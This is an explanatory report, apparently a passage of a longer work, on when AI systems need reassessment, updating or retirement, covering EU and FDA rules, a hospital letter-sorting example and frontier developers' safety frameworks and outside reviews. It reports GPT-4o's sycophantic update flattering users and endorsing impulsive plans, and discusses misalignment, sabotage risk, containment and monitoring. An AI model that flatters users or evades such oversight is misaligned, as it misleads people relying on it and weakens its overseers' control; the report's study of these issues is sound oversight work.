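Replacing the underlying model differs from the other changes because the vendor makes the change, so the vendor remains the provider. The retailer may not know about it. Whether the new model needs a fresh assessment depends mainly on what the vendor planned for, but few vendors can predict in detail how another company's next model will behave.

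CERRE proposes guidance with criteria, examples of changes that do and don't need a fresh approval and, where feasible, numerical thresholds. Its list of changes that could affect compliance includes new arrangements for human oversight. On that view, the referral hospital's doctors might have come close to modifying the system when they stopped reading routine letters. But the Act's definition requires a change to the AI system, and a regulator might decide that how doctors spend their time isn't part of the system. The growth from 200 letters a week to 4,000 is even less likely to count as a modification.

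Staff can also start using an unmodified general-purpose system for high-risk work. In another of CERRE's examples, personnel staff use a general office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, but still rank them by hand. It is unclear whether this makes their employer the provider of a high-risk system. No earlier assessment defines the assistant's purpose, so there is nothing to measure the change against.

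CERRE argues that routine updates should generally remain exempt, because companies might otherwise put off improvements to avoid the paperwork. It acknowledges that many small updates could add up, and suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification. Such checks would also help against bio-creep, but only if they compared the current version with the one the provider originally assessed. CERRE warns that the checks would mean more work for providers.

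### An approved update that upsets other systems

Even a planned, well-tested update to an AI system can cause harm if other systems depend on that system's output. CERRE imagines a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors for surgical patients. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that rating to suggest anaesthetic doses, with more cautious doses for high-risk patients. System C watches for patients who get worse on the ward, and uses the same rating to set how readily it raises an alarm. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

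A's vendor then recalibrates the model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared the change in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the hospital's other systems were tested with A's old scores, so C may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

Suppose the old version overestimated the risk for elderly patients, and the update moves 200 of them a year from the high-risk group to the low-risk one. If 8 per cent of them deteriorate after surgery, that is 16 patients a year. C catches 90 per cent of such cases with the sensitive alarm settings for high-risk patients, but only 70 per cent with the settings for low-risk patients. After the update it therefore misses about 5 a year instead of about 2, even though A's ratings have become more accurate.

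All four vendors might miss the problem. A's vendor can show that A's ratings improved, and C's vendor has released nothing new. Only the hospital knows how the systems are connected, so it is best placed to test C on past patients with A's new ratings before accepting A's update. CERRE concludes that the Act leaves open how to apply "substantial modification" in this case and who would be responsible.

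### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, a company that sells a medical device must normally make a new submission to the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The company decides for itself whether a change meets this test and records its reasons. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. It can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

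The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The last column shows how the parts might look for the letter-sorting model if the FDA regulated it as a device.

| Part | What it contains | Possible entry for the hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether it will reach all users or only some | Retrain once a year on recent letters, for all customers |
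| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, with criteria for passing | Test on 3,000 new letters; the share of urgent letters missed must not exceed that of the authorised version |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining may cause new mistakes on rare conditions, so testers report those separately |

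A plan can cover only specific changes that the company can test, not a general promise to improve the model. The company can't release a version under the plan if it fails the agreed tests, and it generally needs the FDA's agreement before using different tests. A plan also can't cover a change of intended use. For example, the supplier of a model that sorts letters couldn't use a plan for yearly retraining to make the model recommend treatments.

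The example in the table guards against bio-creep by comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised. A careful plan would also compare each new version with the one in use, so that an update doesn't undo improvements made since authorisation.

The main difference from the AI Act is that FDA staff review the plan before the company can rely on it, while for most uses listed in the AI Act, the provider assesses its own plan. The surgical example would be a problem in either system, because a company can't assess effects on other vendors' products that it doesn't know about. Neither system requires a fresh approval merely because a hospital uses the same product on far more patients.

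Few companies have used this option. Dabek and colleagues (2026) found that 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance only at the end of 2024, which may be part of the reason. Some companies may not have intended to retrain their models, and others may have expected to make only minor updates, which need no new submission anyway.

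The plan itself could also put companies off. They have to decide which changes they will want, and how to test them, before they have much experience of the product in use. Adding a plan gives the FDA more to review, which could delay the launch. The count doesn't show which of these reasons matters most, how many devices changed after authorisation, or how often companies used the 43 plans.

### How an organisation controls a change

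An update that is legally exempt from fresh approval may still be unsafe for a particular hospital. The hospital therefore needs its own procedure for accepting new versions, even when the supplier has done everything the law requires.

The hospital first needs a record of what is running, including the model's version, its instructions and settings, the data feeds it uses, and the people and other systems that use its output. A useful record also links every letter to the version that sorted it. The AI Act normally requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a patient whose letter was wrongly marked routine may come to harm later than that. The hospital may therefore want to keep the small record of which version sorted each letter for much longer.

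**Comparison with a fixed reference.** The hospital then runs the new version alongside the current one without showing staff the new version's labels. Each letter gets one of two possible labels. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so doctors need to read only the letters on which the versions disagree to find out which is better.

Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 60 of one week's 4,000 letters. Reading those 60 takes two hours, compared with 133 for all 4,000. If the new version is right about 40 of them and the old version about 20, the update removes a net 20 errors a week. But if 15 of the 20 new errors are urgent letters marked routine, and only 5 of the 40 corrected errors were, the update also adds a net 10 dangerous errors a week.

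This method doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the hospital still needs its monthly random audit. It also needs to run each new version on its 1,000 stored letters and compare the results with those of the last version it fully assessed. The supplier shouldn't have access to the stored letters, because a model trained on them would look better than it is. Doctors have to update the stored answers when guidelines change.

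**Staged release.** A hospital can use a new version in one clinic, or for a tenth of its letters, before using it for everything. Suppose an update dangerously mislabels one letter in 1,000. If the hospital used it for everything, about 16 letters would be affected in four weeks. At a tenth of the volume, between one and two would be, so staging limits the harm even without extra checking. There is an 80 per cent chance that at least one mislabelled letter would appear in those four weeks, but the hospital would discover it only if doctors checked the letters in the trial.

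In the EU, the provider has to establish the legal status of a staged rollout before the first stage. CERRE notes that trying out an updated version on some of a system's real users could count as research or as deployment of the modified system. If it counts as deployment and the change is substantial, the new conformity assessment has to come first. The AI Act also offers a separate route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, which requires, among other things, a registered test plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

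The hospital needs to be able to roll back to the old version quickly, and someone on duty needs the authority to order it. Rolling back is difficult if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and switches every customer at once. The contract should therefore state how long the old version will stay available. Staff also need to rehearse rolling back, because a new version may have changed the format of the data or the settings of connected systems.

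Returning to the old version doesn't correct the letters that the faulty version has already sorted. If the hospital discovers the fault after three days, doctors would have about 1,700 letters to reread, which would take 57 hours. With good version records, the hospital can run those letters through the old version and have doctors read only the ones whose labels differ. At the disagreement rate in the example above, that would be about 26 letters and take less than an hour. If the old version no longer works, for instance because the underlying model is no longer available, the hospital has to use its fallback.

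**Notice to users.** Mohanty and colleagues found that people are poor at noticing updates by themselves. A message that the model "has been improved" doesn't help them. Doctors at the hospital would need to know when the version changed and which letters the model now gets wrong more often, with a few examples. The same notice should go to anyone else who uses the labels, such as the managers who plan staffing, and to those responsible for connected systems.

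An urgent security fix may leave no time for a four-week trial. The hospital could then allow a shorter procedure, testing the fix quickly on the stored letters before release and completing the full comparison within a week. It should still record the version, make sure it can restore the previous one and tell users at once, since none of these steps takes long.

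## How frontier developers reassess their models

The language model inside a product such as the hospital's may come from a company that never planned for referral letters. Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models and sell access to them. They must repeatedly judge whether a model is safe for many uses, including programming, medical questions and personal advice.

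### Why a general-purpose model is harder to reassess

A general-purpose model has no approved scope narrow enough to compare with its actual use. Developers therefore assess whether a model could contribute to certain severe harms, whoever is using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An assessment focused on severe harms can miss smaller, widespread ones, such as a model giving slightly bad advice to millions of people.

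A model's abilities also depend on the tools people attach to it and how much computing power they let it use. If a model succeeds at a difficult task 30 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one success 97 per cent of the time. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound because better tools and methods may bring out more.

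Developers also use their models heavily before releasing them. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. If a model has already worked on the company's own code for months, a test just before public release comes too late to protect against the risks of that internal use.

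### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Updates are frequent too. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in less than a year. It finished rolling out another update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

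The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward in training, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process didn't test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' concerns and released the new version.

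The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the new training had partly rewarded. Scores on a test that resembles the training target tend to rise with training, even if the answers get worse for the people who rely on them.

OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and watched usage and feedback over the next few days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

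Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even if the metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try new versions early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. Keeping these commitments still depends on someone being willing to hold back an update that users like.

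OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. No single event marked this change, but it made flattery more dangerous. Because it had not given the model a new ability to build weapons or break into computers, the update would probably have passed an assessment limited to severe harms.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

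Using a model inside the company first can reveal problems while few people are exposed to them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, OpenAI observed new kinds of failure that its tests had not covered and paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

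But internal use and training also carry risks. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

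Another pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI set out its revised procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment |
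| Staff use | OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely |
| Public release | Safeguards against misuse, and against the model's own unwanted behaviour, have to work at scale |

During research, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This limits what happens after someone has recognised a problem. Recognising the problem with GPT-4o took about two days, so a better test would have helped much more than a faster stop.

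OpenAI is also introducing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case must explain why the evidence is reassuring, so a later reviewer can check whether each reason still holds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the argument harder to build than in aviation or nuclear power.

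### What starts a new assessment

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reassessment. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A report may describe the risks as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the latest full public assessment could by then be seven months out of date.

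Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those models do. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis, starting from the date of its finding rather than the day staff began using the model.

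Anthropic's threshold for dangerous misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and have some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. An unchanged model could cross this threshold if people rely on it more or give it more access. However, neither of the two events clearly covers heavier use of a model that Anthropic has already analysed, so Anthropic might not assess that change until the next scheduled report.

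A separate threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

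In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that one part of its threshold is met only if progress actually speeds up. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI tools doubled it. The pace would be unchanged, so this part of the threshold would not be met, even though half the company's progress would now depend on AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which makes it a poor measure of how much the company relies on AI.

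OpenAI's rules depend more on capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule out that possibility.

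OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet new laws (OpenAI, 2026). According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a material change in a model's capabilities or a riskier integration requires an update, and the framework itself gets a formal review at least once a year.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes early-warning tests that are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a "critical capability level". The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

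| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model significantly more capable or riskier than those already analysed | A High or Critical threshold reached, or impossible to rule out | An early warning that a critical level is near |
| Elapsed time | A report every three to six months | A yearly review of the framework | Regular early-warning tests |
| New release | A separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Tests before release | An assessment of each new model, and of later versions that are materially better |
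| Internal use | An analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | A review before staff use | A safety case before large-scale internal use, for models that could greatly speed up AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| What they can halt | Development and release | Training, staff use and release | Release, and some large-scale internal use |

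In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them.

### The update duties in the EU code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers should run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they set in advance. Those points can depend on time, computing power, stage of development, who has access or which tools the model can use.

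Before placing a model on the market, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been materially undermined. Such grounds can include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. They can also include a better testing method, if it casts doubt on the old results.

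If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. Developers must reassess their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to think it is no longer adequate.

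These duties address growth in use and new tools more directly than the test for a substantial modification does, but they might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. They apply only when a developer has grounds to believe that its earlier reasoning has failed, and OpenAI's tests had mostly given it reason to be confident.

### Why METR's agreement with Anthropic expires

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment.

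The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's risk assessment was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

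A simplified formula shows why the reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model is able to cause it × chance it tries, if able × chance nobody stops it, if it tries

Suppose an assessor puts the first chance at 1 per cent and has no good evidence about the other two. The product of the three is then at most 1 per cent, however badly the model might behave. If the next model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same reasoning shows only that the risk is at most 50 per cent. To bring that limit back to 1 per cent, the developer would have to show that the other two chances multiply to no more than 2 per cent. That requires evidence about the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring, the part of the case that METR found weak.

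These numbers are invented, and the real risk could be far below either limit. But the argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited weakens whenever the model improves, even if nothing has gone wrong. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that an early argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations", and expects later ones to draw on access restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how models tend to behave.

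As models improve, it also becomes harder to show what they cannot do. If every new model scores nearly full marks on a test, the test cannot show how much better the latest one is. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale among its limitations.

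A developer can state in advance when a safety argument will stop applying. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that this conclusion would extend to later models within a specified scope. A model outside that scope needs a new argument, even if nobody has evidence that it is dangerous.

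In 2026, the situation changed within weeks of METR's October review. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

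On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The October conclusion about the July models may still be right, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding what to release in December.

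### Who judges whether a threshold has been crossed

Companies write these thresholds and then decide whether their own models have crossed them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that developers too often put profit ahead of safety and that outside researchers usually arrive only after something has gone wrong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of it afterwards. They must approve a decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small.

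Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and revised the definition of its automated research threshold twice. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after a model approached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. That is a reasonable argument for new rules, but someone without a stake in the model needs to approve them, as with the hospital's triggers.

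Anthropic has also narrowed its promise to stop development. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now firmly commits to delaying development or release in two situations: when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, and when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This might be true, but the new commitment is weakest in a close race with careless competitors, when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest.

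The companies can answer that they do stop in practice. Anthropic reserved the right to pause in other circumstances and has now paused general releases. A board committee at OpenAI can halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to the critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026). To judge whether the committee uses this power often enough, an outsider would also need to know which releases it considered and let through.

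Publishing the reasoning behind an assessment helps outsiders find mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR reached its own conclusion partly from other evidence, including its own tests. A developer can therefore be right about the current risk while using a method that would not detect a later change.

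Outside reviewers can still miss problems that a company has not noticed. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A gap that long must have begun before the February report, so at least one full assessment described the safeguards without mentioning it. Any argument about how well safeguards work depends on their running, so someone has to test whether they are.

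Reviewers' access has improved, though unevenly. For the October review, METR's staff saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. That month, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors and had no veto over their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the first results of such access. The reviewers could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the reasoning behind its conclusions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside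 researchers "employee level" access, but NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

METR also ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Using one reviewer across several companies makes it harder for each company to choose a flattering method. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a voluntary review can't cover a company that declines.

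The US proposal would have government agencies define hazard levels and place independent examiners inside the companies, as already happens at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners would see decisions as the companies made them, whereas METR published its October review 97 days after the date Anthropic's report applied to. Finding qualified examiners would be difficult because few people outside the companies know how to test such models, and Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review.

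Amodei seems to accept that voluntary restraint may not be enough. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The outside reviewers can now tell the public that a company has misjudged its own threshold, but they cannot order a halt.

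## When and how an AI system is retired

Retirement ends a system's use for good, so an organisation has to know what would justify it and who will do the system's work afterwards. A company that pauses a model instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, can resume later.

### Reasons to retire a system

OSFI's guideline for Canadian banks and insurers lists several reasons to retire a model. One is poor performance, such as a severe failure, repeated breaches of monitoring limits or excessive overrides. An institution may also retire a model that works as well as it ever did, because business, regulation or strategy has changed, because the model's data or methods are obsolete, or because it costs more than it is worth.

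OSFI doesn't specify how many breaches count as repeated or how many overrides are excessive. Excessive overrides may also result from the doctors' errors rather than the model's. Suppose doctors at the referral hospital overrule the model on 400 of 4,000 letters in a week, but the monthly audit suggests it gets only about 80 wrong. At least 320 of the overrides would then be mistakes. The hospital would have a serious problem, but handing all the sorting to the same doctors would probably make it worse.

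NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is part of a voluntary US framework for managing AI risks, which NIST is now revising. It calls for organisations to assign people to supersede, disengage or deactivate any AI system whose performance or results don't fit its intended use. Organisations should also be able to phase systems out without creating new risks, and to cope if a supplier's high-risk system fails. When planning how to manage risks, they should consider workable alternatives that don't use AI.

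*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stricter NIST rule for emergencies. If severe harm is happening, significant harm is imminent or there is a risk of catastrophe, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk. This is a rule for suspension, since the system may return. Stopping safely matters because switching a system off can also hurt people who depend on it.

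An organisation has four main options when a system is no longer good enough.

| Option | What it means | When it fits | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Use the system for less, or check it more | The fault affects a part of the work that people can identify | Doctors read every letter about hearts |
| Suspension | Stop using it until someone decides whether it may return | Serious harm is possible and nobody yet knows the cause | Doctors sort all letters by hand while the supplier investigates |
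| Replacement | Give the same work to another system | Automation still makes sense and a better system exists | The hospital switches to another supplier's model |
| Retirement without a replacement | End the system's use and do the work another way, or not at all | No available system is worth its risks and costs | Doctors go back to sorting letters permanently |

Replacing an AI system also means retiring the old one, because its data, records and connections remain after the new system starts. An organisation that treats replacement as an ordinary update may never deal with them.

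### A retirement rule for the referral hospital

The hospital already has thresholds that start a review. A retirement rule must specify what happens when reviews and repairs keep failing. The numbers below are illustrative.

The first condition is a failed repair. The hospital plans to retire the model if the monthly audit breaches its limit of 48 errors, the supplier fixes the fault, and the audit breaches the limit again within six months. The probability of a second breach is only about 2.5 per cent if the fix has brought the error rate back to 2 per cent, but about 98 per cent if the rate is still 3 per cent.

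The second condition is that the model no longer saves time. Reading all 4,000 letters takes 133 hours a week, and the monthly audit adds about 12 hours a week. If doctors have to read more than about nine in ten letters to keep patients safe, the model takes more of their time than it saves, even without counting the supplier's fee. A restriction can therefore become a reason to retire the model if it lasts too long, and the hospital could set the limit at three months.

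The hospital also plans to retire the model if a suspension lasts three months with no agreed return date, if the supplier stops maintaining it, or if a change in the law rules out its use.

A model that breaches these conditions may still be better than the fallback. If the model gets 3 per cent of letters wrong and overworked doctors would get 5 per cent wrong, switching it off at once would harm patients. The committee could then keep the model for a limited time, but only after comparing it with the fallback and setting a date by which the fallback will be good enough. Without that date, the hospital could keep using a poor model indefinitely because the fallback is still worse.

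### The Australian procedure

Australia's technical standard for AI in government sets out what agencies must do once they have decided to retire a system. Its *Statement 40* covers the retirement plan.

An agency first defines the scope by listing which components it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose. It also gives the reason and follows the rules on government records. At the hospital, the list would include the model, the feed of incoming letters, the labels on doctors' screens and the managers' staffing forecast.

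The agency then analyses the impact of retirement on its operations, the people affected and its legal obligations, to find dependencies, risks and any alternatives needed to keep the service running. The hospital would need to know how many hours of reading the model has replaced and which other software uses its labels.

The agency must then tell employees, partners and users when the system will end, why, and what effects to expect. It must also address their concerns and help them find alternatives. Giving notice can uncover uses that nobody recorded, because someone who depends on the labels may object. The standard also suggests considering a review of what went well and badly over the system's life, which would help the hospital choose its next model.

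In the last step, shutdown, the agency securely decommissions or repurposes the computing resources the system used, including shared ones. The Australian Government's *Decommission* adds steps for AI agents. The agency must shut down each agent's processes, deal with its stored data or memory, and remove or repurpose the tools, logs and other resources that belong to it. If the hospital had an agent that read letters and booked appointments, removing it from doctors' screens might leave it running in the background, with access to the booking system and patients' details in its memory.

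*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on an EU website, recommends planning a system's retirement when the organisation first designs it. The text distinguishes the sources that feed a system from the processes that use its output. For example, if a bank retires a fraud detector but leaves one connection running, customers could still receive false alarms about their cards. For critical systems, the text suggests briefly running the old and new versions side by side. If no new system is coming, the organisation has to make sure people are ready to do the work by hand before the old system stops.

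### What to keep and what to delete

An organisation that retires a system has good reasons both to keep the system and its records and to delete them. OSFI expects institutions to keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period, as a benchmark or fallback. People harmed by a decision may also need the records to prove the harm. But European data protection law doesn't allow organisations to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, and that purpose may end when the system is retired.

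The conflict is greatest for AI agents, because the Australian steps include removing or repurposing logs, which are often the best evidence of what an agent did. An agency therefore has to check which logs count as records before it clears them.

Deleting the training data may not remove all the personal details in it, because a model can memorise parts of that data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* advises treating an archived model as carefully as the raw data unless tests show that nobody can extract personal details from it. Before deleting anything, an organisation should check for unanswered requests from people whose data is involved and for legal orders to preserve evidence. It should record what it deleted, when, and who authorised it. Backups need the same treatment, since deleting a file often leaves copies.

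The hospital could decide separately for each item.

| Item | Reason to keep it | Reason to delete it | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters used for training | Investigating a fault | They contain patients' details and no longer serve their purpose | Delete them once any open investigation ends |
| Record of each letter's label and model version | Tracing harm that appears later | It identifies patients | Keep it under restricted access until a set date |
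| The model | Benchmark or fallback | It may have memorised details from letters | Encrypt it, limit access and set a deletion date |
| The 1,000 stored test letters | Testing a replacement | They contain patients' details | Remove names and other identifying details |

A retired model is more useful as a benchmark than as a fallback. Its replacement should at least do better than the old one on the same test letters. But a model that the hospital retired for missing urgent letters is a dangerous fallback, and even a good model becomes outdated as guidelines change. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the hospital can keep a copy only if the contract provides for one. The hospital can still save the model's answers to the test letters, which is enough for a comparison.

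### Who stopped 61 public-sector systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled (*Automating Public Services*, 2022). They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 cases and studied 12 in detail, interviewing 23 people.

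In 31 of the 61 cases, governments stopped a system after putting it into use, in nine after a pilot and in three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Excluding those 18, 72 per cent of the systems were already in use when governments stopped them.

Most cases had more than one cause.

| Factor in the decision | Number of cases |
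|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including city bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

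Agencies' own doubts were the most common factor, so officials sometimes act on evidence that a system isn't working. But outside pressure was also common once a system was in use. Of the 31 systems that governments stopped at that stage, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 involved investigative or critical media coverage.

These numbers probably overstate the role of journalists and campaigners. A system that made the news is easier to find than one an agency quietly switched off, and few governments publish lists of the systems they use. The study can't show what share of systems governments retire, or how many they should have retired but didn't.

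A faulty system can stay in use for years. Michigan used software called MiDAS for two years to detect fraud in unemployment claims, despite known problems. Some people went bankrupt or lost their homes because of false accusations. The state stopped the automated assessments under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit, and in 2017 it passed a law requiring people to do the assessments. Redden and colleagues count this as a return to human judgement, but they acknowledge that human assessors have biases too.

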